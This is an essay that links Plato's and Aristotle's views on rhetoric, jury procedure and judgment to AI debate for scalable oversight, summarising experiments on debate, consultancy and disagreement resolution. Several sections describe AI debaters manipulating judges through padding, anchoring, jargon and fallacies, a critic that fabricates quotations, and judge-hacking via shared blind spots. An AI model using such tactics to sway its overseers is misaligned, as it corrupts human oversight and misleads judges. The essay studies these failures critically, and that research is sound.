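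Christof Rapp's solution is that Aristotle objects to the handbooks' priorities and to their ready-made formulas, which forced speakers to leave the subject. Dow (2007), in *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, goes further and argues that Aristotle's target in I.1 is set-piece devices for manipulating emotion, which a speaker could use whatever the facts were. One such device seems to be bringing one's weeping children before the jury, which works equally well for the guilty and the innocent. The wording gives this reading some support, since the Greek term that Roberts translates as "prejudice" can also mean slander, which is something speakers do and hardly an emotion.

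Dow counts an emotional appeal as a proof only if it meets his standard of proper grounds. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Passions and Persuasion in Aristotle's Rhetoric* points out that this commits Aristotle to the view that emotions represent the world as being a certain way, as anger represents someone as having wronged us. Only then can feeling an emotion amount to accepting a premise. A joke that puts the jurors in a good mood represents nothing about the case, so on this view telling it is not part of the art of rhetoric. Rapp is more permissive. He lets the other proofs support the argument, so a speaker could calm hostile jurors just to get them to listen.

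Dow and Rapp both make better sense of the text than theories that blame a careless editor, and their readings also fit the carpenter's rule. A carpenter may measure any piece of wood with the rule, but must not bend it to get the length he wants. Similarly, a speaker may show jurors a real outrage and let them judge it, but must not use the weeping children to distort their judgment.

### Influence that carries information

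A misleading speech can meet Dow's standard. Aristotle advises speakers to present coincidences as deliberate choices when praising someone (1367b). In an example Dow invents, a speaker praises a woman's compassion because she often visits sick people in hospital, but knows that she visited several of them to collect debts. The listeners do not know this, so the visits give them proper grounds for a conclusion that the speaker has reason to doubt.

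Training AI on a judge's verdicts needs a test that depends on the answer. A feature of a speech carries information if it appears more often in speeches for the true side than in speeches for the false side. The rule for using it is Bayes' theorem:

odds that a speaker is right, given the feature = odds beforehand × (share of true-side speeches with the feature ÷ share of false-side speeches with it)

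Suppose 60% of speakers on the true side can produce a supporting document, but only 30% on the false side can. The ratio is 2, so a document turns even odds into two to one, or a 67% chance that the speaker is right. If 60% of speakers on both sides can produce one, the ratio is 1 and the judge should ignore the document. A judge who still believes the speaker more because of it has been influenced by something that carries no information.

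Aristotle draws a related distinction between signs. A woman who is producing milk has had a child, and he calls this kind of sign a complete proof. A man who is breathing fast may have a fever, but he may also have been running. His fast breathing is some evidence of fever, and its strength depends on how often healthy men breathe fast.

Each of the three proofs (character, emotion and argument) can help an audience find the truth or mislead it. An argument can be fallacious, and an emotion can respond to a real outrage. Dow (2018), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, notes that psychologists class emotion among the "peripheral" routes to persuasion, as opposed to the direct route. That classification concerns how a message affects people, so it doesn't settle whether the effect is a guide to the truth. A doctor's calm manner may reassure a patient without any argument, and still be good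 evidence of competence if doctors who are out of their depth tend to panic.

AI debate differs most from a trial in how well a speaker's apparent character works as evidence. A human liar may hesitate or contradict himself, so composure can count in a witness's favour. Two copies of one language model can sound equally composed whichever side they argue, in which case composure doesn't help a judge tell who is right. Technical vocabulary suggests expertise in people because it takes them years to acquire, but a model can produce it immediately for either side. Aristotle thinks that character persuades most where nobody can be certain, so judges may be most open to these signals on the questions they are least able to check.

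### Detective stories with known culprits

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University measured this kind of influence on human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They chose four short detective stories with known solutions, leaving out any about serious crimes, and paired the culprit in each with the innocent suspect whom readers had most strongly suspected. One language model then argued that the culprit was guilty, and another accused the innocent suspect.

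The debates had six turns, three for each side. Each debater set out the facts that suited its case without accusing anyone, then accused its suspect, then answered the other side. The rules let debaters interpret the evidence in the story but not invent any. Judges read only the debate.

For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and sixteen manipulated versions, for a total of 68 debates. For each manipulated version, they had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four known weaknesses in people's judgment. They made two versions for each combination of weakness and side (true or false).

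The researchers recruited judges online and paid them $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit. Each judge read one debate. The researchers excluded 31 people who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369 verdicts. Their preregistered main hypothesis was that verdicts would shift toward the manipulated side.

Verdicts moved toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, that side would win about 59% of the time.

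| Weakness | What the researchers changed | Shift toward the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: favouring longer speeches | A longer speech with one more supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring: clinging to the first thing heard | The position of facts already in the debate | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon: trusting technical language | Professional-sounding terms that added no substance | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
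| Fallacies: overlooking bad reasoning | Faults such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single kind had a statistically significant effect, but only about 70 people judged each one. The study found no evidence that the four differed in strength. The result supports the claim that the techniques work as a collection, but it doesn't show which of them work.

The techniques resemble things Aristotle described. Jargon imitates good sense, one of the qualities that make a speaker credible. The fallacies include Demades' confusion of "after" with "because of". None of the four techniques appealed to emotion, so the experiment did not test the influence that worried Aristotle most in *Rhetoric* I.1.

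After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias. About 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others who had read one. They may have felt the suspicion that Aristotle expected in listeners who notice artifice. Or they may have rejected the speaker's case first, which made them readier to call the speaker biased.

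Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges do better if someone directs their attention to such evidence. These figures don't show whether this would help, because the people who looked for physical evidence may already have been better at solving mysteries.

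### An opponent who could not answer

The most important limit of the experiment is that the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal but left the other side's turns as they were in the ordinary debate. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the rewriting, but it kept the opponent from answering the new claims, and such answers are supposed to make debate work. If the manipulated side now claims that only the cook or the gardener could have had a key, a live opponent could reply that the nephew had one too. In the experiment, the opponent's rebuttal answered the original speech, which the judge never saw.

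Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond. Their design does not support this, because the other side could speak but could not address the manipulation. Their result is better read as a measure of how much style sways judges when it goes unchallenged. There is some reason to expect a reply to help. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, letting the proposer answer a dishonest critic recovered much of the accuracy that a weakened judge had lost.

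The researchers also screened the manipulated debates, using six AI models as judges. They kept a version only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI model, and an average attempt at jargon or padding would probably achieve less. But screening makes the test a more realistic guide to training, which also keeps whatever moves the judge, over many more rounds. The critics in earlier experiments learned to use length and harsh language without anyone telling them to.

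There were only four stories, and the statistical model has no term for differences between them. The interval therefore mostly reflects which people happened to take part, and another set of stories could give a different answer. The longer speeches also do not test style alone, because they contained an extra reason, and a judge who gives that reason some weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

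The effect of speaking order is similarly hard to isolate. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues read as a substantial advantage for the first speaker. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves. An order effect is still plausible, because judges favoured the first speaker in both pairs of stories.

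### A tool for both sides

The researchers gave the techniques to each side in turn so that they could estimate how much a side gains from them, regardless of whether it is right. If only the false side had used the techniques, a fall in accuracy could have meant that they are especially useful to liars, whereas if only the true side had used them, they would have looked like an aid to good judgment.

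However, their model uses one number for this gain, averaged over the true and false sides, so it does not test whether the two sides gain equally. The experiment shows that either side can use these techniques, but not whether the techniques are exactly symmetric in Scott Alexander's sense.

If these techniques help either side equally, their effect on accuracy depends on who uses them. The measured shift is about 0.35 in log-odds. Suppose the true side would win 65% of debates if neither side used them. It would win about 73% if only it used them and 57% if only the false side did. If both used them equally, the effects would cancel and it would again win 65%.

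The two debaters' persuasive techniques may not cancel out, because training may not supply them in equal amounts. A debater on the true side can often improve by finding better evidence, while one on the false side has less evidence to find and so may gain more from working on its style. In a game with a proposer and a critic, the two roles also differ in what they say and when they say it, so a technique may suit one role better than the other.

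Arguing for the truth gave only a small advantage in these debates. Averaging the 63% and the 41%, which removes the benefit of speaking first, gives an accuracy of 52%. Being right therefore raised a debater's chance of winning by about two percentage points, while a manipulated speech raised it by more than eight. By the same arithmetic, the true side would win only about 43% of debates in which its opponent alone used these techniques. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the most suspicious innocent person in each story, and the 52% is uncertain because there were only four stories.

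## Rules for a contest of arguments

In the Brown University experiment, judges heard manipulated speeches that the other side had no chance to answer. Whether a padded or misleading speech succeeds depends partly on who may reply, at what length, and with what evidence. Anyone who designs a debate between AI systems has to settle these questions, as Athenian law did for the courts. Plato and Aristotle disagreed about how well the law had settled them.

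### Keeping to the subject

Aristotle thought courts could protect a sound case by restricting what speakers say. The Areopagus, a council of former magistrates that tried deliberate killings, forbade litigants to talk about anything outside the matter in dispute, which he calls "sound law and custom" (1354a). In his view, a litigant only has to show that something did or did not happen. He thinks the law should settle as much as possible in advance, because a city can find a few wise lawgivers more easily than many wise jurors. He adds that lawgivers have time to think and make general rules for the future, while jurors decide about people they may like or hate.

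A developer can narrow the question in the same way by telling the judge to rule only on whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues did this in their training experiment and noticed a drawback. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer, so a judge who sees the critic expose a mistake may have to solve the problem itself before ruling.

Litigants in ordinary private suits also swore to keep to the point, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school. But no presiding judge could stop a speaker who broke the oath, and surviving speeches often dwell on the speaker's public services and the opponent's bad character.

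### The water clock

The courts could enforce a time limit more easily. An attendant let water run out of a clay pot while the litigant spoke. In private suits, he stopped the flow when the clerk read out a law or a witness's statement. In the largest private suits, each side had ten measures of water for its main speech and three for its reply. A pot that archaeologists found in the Athenian marketplace holds two measures and empties in about six minutes, so the main speech lasted about half an hour.

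Plato thought time limits harmed both listeners and speakers. In the *Apology* (37a–b) Socrates, just convicted, tells the jury that he cannot convince them of his innocence because they have talked together for so short a time. He believes he would have succeeded if Athens, like other cities, gave capital trials several days. Equal time on the water clock favored his accusers, because they could repeat an old slander in a sentence and he needed much longer to dispel it.

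The *Theaetetus* (172c–173b) contrasts philosophers with people who spend their lives in court. Philosophers have the leisure to drop one argument for another, and do not mind how long a discussion takes if it reaches the truth. The litigant hurries because the water clock is running, while his opponent stands over him with a written statement of the case that he may not stray from. He learns to flatter the jury as a slave flatters a master, and his character becomes crooked. Plato thus counts this restriction, which Aristotle praised, among the things that corrupt a speaker. Socrates' own trial supports Plato, since Socrates began his defence with decades-old rumours that were not in the indictment, and a strict rule of relevance would have kept him from answering them.

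Word limits in AI debate involve the same trade-off. They kept Kenton and colleagues' critic from winning by length alone, but the team concedes that such limits may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The citizens on the yearly jury panel also swore to listen to both accuser and defendant and to vote on the charge itself. Demosthenes, opening his speech *On the Crown* in 330 BC, claimed that the oath also obliged them to let each litigant arrange his case as he chose. Experimenters can build some of this fairness into the procedure instead of relying on the judge's conscience. In one study of human debaters, described below, both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, and the judge saw neither side's latest speech until both had been submitted, because liars often took longer to write.

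### Long speeches and short answers

Plato's fullest argument about procedure comes in the *Protagoras* (334c–338e). Protagoras has won applause for a speech about how the same thing can be good for one creature and bad for another. Socrates says he has a poor memory and asks for shorter answers. Protagoras asks who will decide how short they should be. He says he has fought many contests of words and would never have become famous if he had argued on his opponents' terms. When Socrates gets up to leave, their friends step in. Alcibiades accuses Protagoras of drawing out his answers until most listeners have forgotten the question. Hippias, another sophist, suggests they choose an umpire to keep both men to a moderate length.

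Socrates rejects the idea of an umpire. He argues that someone inferior to the speakers would have no business supervising them, an equal would do just what they would do, and they could not find anyone wiser than Protagoras. He proposes instead that he and Protagoras take turns as questioner, with everyone present supervising.

Socrates' objection applies to anyone who judges the arguments, including the weaker model in an AI debate. But Hippias asked only for someone to control the length of the speeches, which takes no wisdom. Protagoras has a better complaint than Plato allows him, because Socrates is good at short answers. In debates between copies of one AI model, the developer sets the rules, so neither side can insist on the format it prefers. A format can still favour one role, as it did when Wells and colleagues' critic learned to save its attack for the last turn.

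### Questioner and answerer

Aristotle wrote rules for the kind of exchange Socrates wanted in the eighth book of the *Topics*, his handbook of dialectic. The answerer defends a thesis. The questioner tries to get him to accept premises that contradict it, using only questions that he can answer with yes or no. Several of the rules concern fair play:

- After giving several examples, the questioner may ask the answerer either to accept the general claim or to produce a counterexample (157a–b).
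- An answerer who refuses the claim and offers no counterexample or opposing argument is being obstructive (160b).
- A questioner who goes on for too long is arguing badly, since a proper deduction needs few premises (158a).
- The worst kind of objection is one that would take longer to answer than the discussion allows (161a).

The last of these resembles the obfuscated argument, which wins because nobody has time to find its flaw. Aristotle condemns the trick but gives no way to stop it.

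A critic that attacks a proposed solution does the questioner's job, and its best move is also a counterexample. Gould and colleagues examined what critiques and rebuttals contribute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict on every exchange, and the probability it assigned to that word served as a score. The researchers then calculated how often they would get a correct solution by picking the one the judge scored highest from increasingly large batches.

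Without a critic, choosing from larger batches of solutions to programming problems made the solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and ARC puzzles, but lowered it on theorems that the proposer had to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Part of any gain might come from the extra text, so the researchers also let the proposer think privately for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but private thinking helped more on the theorems.

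The weakness of a judge that answers in one word probably doesn't explain these results. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only a weakened judge, but letting the judge reason before its verdict on the programming problems changed little, except that it did better when there was no critic. The evidence is thin. The main experiment used 28 questions, chosen because the proposer usually failed them, although a check on 30 randomly chosen questions of varying difficulty showed similar trends.

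One of their published critiques shows how much a judge can rely on an unchecked counterexample. The problem asks how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching diagram. The solution used a formula guessed from one sample. The successful critique tried a starting point with just two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. The judge then gave the solution no chance of being correct. The formula is wrong, but so is the critic's figure. The walker reaches one neighbour in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. A less successful critique tried the same case, calculated 6, and decided that the formula matched. A judge able to run a short simulation would have caught both critiques' mistakes.

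### Evidence that no speaker wrote

In *Rhetoric* I.15 Aristotle lists five proofs that a speaker uses rather than invents: laws, witnesses, contracts, statements made under torture, and oaths. These are hard to make up, but Aristotle explains how to argue for or against each. He advises a litigant without witnesses to say that probabilities cannot be bribed, and one with witnesses to say that probabilities cannot be tried for lying. Both sides therefore have to account for independent evidence, though they can still argue about it.

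*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave quotations this role. The researchers recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Two debaters defended assigned answers, one right and one wrong, in turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge's screen highlighted verified quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented sentences as the story's. The researchers chose these limits after a pilot in which debaters often left longer limits unused and struggled to argue coherently within shorter ones.

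The judge could comment and ask questions after each round, and decided when to stop. The scoring rule made judges weigh what another round was worth:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who continues twice and then assigns 80% probability to the right answer scores −0.42, while one who assigns 50% to each answer at the start scores −1.

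| Who argued | Sessions | Judges right | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | −1.16 |

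Debate between people beat consultancy by ten points (*p* = 0.04), and was the only arrangement in which judges outscored someone who rated every question 50-50. Judges did no better when GPT-4, then among the strongest models, faced an opponent than when it argued alone. GPT-4 argued badly and was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

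Human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, yet they deceived the judge 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer. A dishonest consultant can quote accurately and leave out the passage that matters. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent supplies the missing passage, and human debaters needed to show only 3.5% of the story on average. Checking quotations is therefore most useful when an opponent can also quote from the story.

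Socrates wanted more time with his jurors, but these judges often ended debates when they could have continued. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

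Letting the judge ask questions also seemed valuable. In pilots without questions, debaters could not tell whether they had already answered a point, so they argued it again, and judges stayed confused about basic matters. The evidence is weaker for AI judges, since Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from such questions in preliminary runs.

Because the judges could not read the story, each quotation gave them new information. When judges in later experiments could see the same material as the debaters, a quotation only pointed them to a line they could have read themselves. The advantage of debate was smaller and less consistent in those experiments, and Elasky and colleagues found it in only three of their five pairs of models. Checking quotations would still have helped against Kenton and colleagues' critic, which made up quotations when it faced a weakened judge. A simple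 text search of the proposer's solution could have exposed them.

### Counting points or reaching agreement

In the first book of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that injustice is more advantageous than justice, and Socrates considers two ways of answering him (348a–b). He and Glaucon, Plato's brother, could give a speech listing the advantages of justice, Thrasymachus could reply with another, and they could speak again. Someone would then have to count and measure the good things in each speech, and they would need jurors to decide. Or they could carry on as before, getting each other's agreement at each step, and so be both jurors and advocates. Glaucon and Socrates both prefer the second way.

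A juror can't easily decide by counting advantages, because ten small ones may not outweigh one large one, and neither speech provides a way to compare them. In an exchange by agreement, each participant only has to accept or reject the next step. But someone still has to judge, and Socrates' proposal moves that role from outsiders, who may know little, to the participants, who know more but have a stake in the result.

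AI debates can be designed for either kind of decision. Irving and colleagues wanted the argument to narrow to a single point that the judge could settle. In its 2023 update on debate research, the AI company Anthropic described a design in which the judge weighs the whole transcript rather than focusing on a single "crux", the point that decides the disagreement. Anthropic expected this design to be less brittle, but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle and others perhaps impossible.

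Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried something closer to Socrates' second method. They borrowed from human mediation, but their protocol has no mediator. Two AI experts answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, reconsiders how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and chooses an answer. In the debates used for comparison, the experts had to defend their first answers for five rounds.

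The multiple-choice questions came from three difficult sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept the 620 cases in which the experts disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three sets and both judges.

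| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Judge reads both experts' separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge reads a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads a disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |

### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison is fair in some respects. Both methods used the same questions, experts and judges. The debaters defended answers they had reached on their own, which is fairer to debate than assigning one of them a false answer. Jiang and colleagues also ran each debate in both speaking orders and averaged the results.

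The average of 62.1% is still lower than the 64.6% that a judge would get by always believing the stronger expert. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a subset in which each expert was right about half the time, so always believing one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution scored higher than debate in 11 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. The simple average across all 12 was about 59% for disagreement resolution and 42% for debate. The conversation in disagreement resolution therefore gives judges useful information beyond which expert is speaking, and these judges handled debates very badly.

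Part of the gap comes from weak judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers also compared judges of different ability, including the stronger GPT-4. Disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with the stronger ones. None of the judges could ask questions, and nobody had trained the debaters or selected their best arguments. The result shows that very weak judges get little from an unpolished debate, a narrower finding than the overall averages suggest.

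Jiang and colleagues also prove that agreement beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the experts' confidence is accurate. They measure this accuracy by β, the average squared gap between the probability an expert gave and the outcome (1 or 0). Apart from a small allowance for judges who reject an agreed answer, the proof guarantees that the judge will be right at least 1 − 8β of the time. A very weak judge of a debate is right about half the time, so the guarantee is useful only if β is below 0.0625. But the experiment recorded confidence as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so β could never fall below 0.0625, and the proof guarantees no advantage in this experiment.

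### The missing incentive to object

The judge did almost nothing to resolve disagreements. When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, although more than a third of those answers were wrong. The 62.1% figure therefore almost entirely measures how often the experts persuaded each other of the right answer. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, they often persuaded each other of a wrong one. Claude alone was right 63.6% of the time, but after it conferred with GPT-4o, the judges were right only about 38% of the time.

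The main objection to replacing the contest is that it removes the reward for exposing errors. In a zero-sum debate, a model that lets a false claim pass gives up a chance to win. If a developer rewarded both experts whenever the judge approved their joint answer, the experts would have earned the reward 605 times out of 607 by agreeing on any answer. Training on that reward would favour quick agreement, whether or not the answer was true. Jiang and colleagues did not train any models, and they acknowledge the danger of what they call "agreement traps". But they assume that the experts are honest, and say that a dishonest model would undermine both methods to a similar degree. This seems wrong for training, where debate at least rewards one side for objecting.

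A milder form of cooperation has met the same criticism. Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the proposer. A reader commenting on their post objected that this sounded less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader", and that scalable oversight needs the adversarial test. A cooperative critic might not stay cooperative under an adversarial reward anyway, since Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" did not.

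Aristotle saw that the cooperative rules depend on what the participants want. In the *Topics* (161a) he says that anyone who obstructs a common task is a bad partner, and that discussion is a common task except between people competing to win, since they cannot both succeed. His rules for answerers, like Jiang and colleagues' method, suit partners who already want the truth, and a developer who could count on debaters to want it would have much less need for a judge.

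Plato also shows agreement breaking down. Soon after Socrates proposes his method, Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes his own answers (349a). He later says that he will just nod, as people do to old women telling stories (350e). At the start of the second book, Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave in too soon, like a charmed snake, and argues for injustice himself in a long speech so that Socrates will have to answer the case properly.

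## Who is fit to judge

Whatever rules a debate follows, someone has to decide who won. In Plato's *Laches*, two fathers ask two generals whether their sons should learn to fight in heavy armour. Nicias recommends the lessons and Laches thinks them worthless, so one of the fathers, Lysimachus, asks Socrates to cast the deciding vote (184c–d). Socrates asks whether he means to do whatever most of them approve, and Lysimachus replies that he doesn't see what else he could do.

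### Knowledge and numbers

Socrates then asks the other father, Melesias, whether he would take advice about his son's athletic training from the majority or from the one man who had trained under a good coach. Melesias chooses the one man, and Socrates concludes that a good decision depends on knowledge, not numbers (184e). In the *Crito* (47a–48a) he applies the principle to himself. He is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants him to escape, partly because most people will blame his friends for letting him die. Socrates answers that an athlete listens to his doctor or trainer, and will ruin his body if he follows people who know nothing about it.

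Hardly anyone would dispute that we should follow the one who knows, but this does not help Lysimachus much. The two experienced men he has consulted disagree, so he first has to find out which of them knows. Socrates suggests looking for people who can name their good teachers or point to good work of their own (185e–186b). He then examines the generals, and by the end of the dialogue nobody present, Socrates included, can say what courage is. A developer choosing a judge for AI debates can apply the test of good work by counting the judge's correct verdicts, but only on questions that someone can already answer.

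### Aristotle's feast

Aristotle cautiously defends the judgment of the many in the *Politics* (1281a–1282a). He suggests that people who are individually unremarkable may judge better together than the few best, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. Each has some share of good sense. Different listeners notice different parts of a poem or piece of music, and between them they notice all of it. He adds that this is not true of every crowd, since some are hardly better than animals.

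Aristotle considers an objection like Plato's, that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient correctly. He replies that a person can be educated in medicine without practising it, and that the maker is sometimes not the best judge of what he makes. The householder judges a house better than the builder does, and the diner judges a feast better than the cook. The second reply works when people can tell how good something is by using it. A diner can taste whether the food is good, but the children who judged Plato's doctor could not tell by taste whether his medicine worked. Similarly, someone who uses a program can tell that it crashes, but may never learn that it leaks passwords.

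Aristotle concludes that ordinary citizens should elect officials and examine their conduct afterwards, but should not hold the highest offices individually. Scalable oversight gives people a similar role, since they check work they could not have done themselves.

In the *Metaphysics* (995b2–4), Aristotle says that whoever has heard all the competing arguments, as if they were parties in a lawsuit, must be better placed to judge. He is describing a philosopher who collects the difficulties of a subject before a long inquiry, so the passage gives less support to debate judged by a juror who hears two speeches and votes.

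Aristotle thought less of actual jurors. In the *Rhetoric* (1354b), he says that jurors give in to speakers, while members of the Assembly guard against irrelevant talk because they are deciding matters that affect them. He also complains that self-interest distorts judgment, but the two remarks are consistent if a personal stake does harm only when it makes someone want one side to win, and helps when it makes them need the right answer. People whom researchers pay to judge debates about unfamiliar subjects are closer to the jurors. They also share the limit Aristotle describes at 1357a, that listeners can't follow a long chain of reasoning, and adding more judges doesn't help if none of them can follow it.

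### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each juror independently picks the right one with probability *p*. A majority of 11 jurors is right if at least six of them are:

probability that the majority is right = Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*)

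C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of 11. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Larger juries strengthen both effects. With 501 jurors, the majority is almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second.

Plato and Aristotle could both accept this arithmetic. An expert who is right 90% of the time beats a majority vote of 11 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, but about 41 such jurors would match the expert. They disagree over whether ordinary people do better than a coin toss on questions that require knowledge. If they do worse, adding people makes the verdict worse, as Plato would expect.

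The theorem also captures only part of Aristotle's argument, in which guests bring different dishes and listeners notice different things. Condorcet's jurors all answer the same question with the same reliability, and a majority of them does better than a single juror only because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

### Errors that judges share

Mistakes do not cancel when jurors make the same ones. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions but only 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because of a common misconception. The average is still 60%. A majority of 11 would now be right 74% of the time instead of 75%, but no jury of any size could get above 80%, because a large jury would almost always be wrong on the misleading fifth.

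Later in the *Politics* (1286a), Aristotle says that a crowd is harder to corrupt than one man, as a large body of water is harder to spoil than a small one. He argues that anger can warp one man's judgment, but that everyone is unlikely to get angry and go wrong together. That is plausible when each person has private reasons for anger, but much less so when they have all just heard the same speech.

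AI judges may share errors more often than people do, since developers train them on similar text by similar methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions that one model, Jev, had confidently got wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three other judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. The overlap would be smaller on ordinary questions, since these were chosen because one model failed on them, and when four models reject an answer key, the key may be wrong. But juries of models were also tested on seven whole sets of questions, and no jury reliably beat its most accurate member on any of them.

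When judges report scores instead of votes, a single corrupted judge can shift a simple average by any amount, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL*. They treat sycophancy and needless refusals as corruption. A majority vote limits the damage because a corrupted judge still has only one vote.

Debate adds an opponent who looks for the shared errors. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make this theoretical case in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, the debaters narrow the dispute to a small claim that the judge can decide. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and his co-authors argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

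Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose a judge gets 1% of small claims wrong. If the errors are random, a liar who takes the dispute down to a false claim wins one time in a hundred. If the judge always misjudges one recognizable kind of claim, a liar who can steer the debate to a claim of that kind wins every time. Adding copies of the same judge does not help. But if three judges have blind spots that do not overlap, at most one of them will misjudge any claim, and the majority is always right. The evidence from rubric judges suggests that AI models' blind spots often overlap.

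### People who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* (October 2026), by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, is also the most direct test of whether debate corrects judges who are already mistaken. A version will appear at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that many people know little about, including quantum computers, nuclear fusion, mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They wrote ten questions per subject, each with a true statement and a false one.

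The researchers recruited native English speakers online as judges and told them not to look anything up. After excluding people who were inattentive or rushed, they had 507 judges across five experiments. Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Roughly half held a true general belief and the rest a false one. Next, the judges chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three speeches of up to 100 words, and chose again.

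One of the published debates is about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or merely funded research and gave up. The debater defending the true answer, that it banned them, cites Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The debater defending the false answer replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has never heard of Concorde has no quotation to check or program to run, so has to decide which speaker sounds better informed.

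| What the judges did | Number | Right before | Right after | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a lone consultant | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 judges | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.369 |
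| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 judges | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

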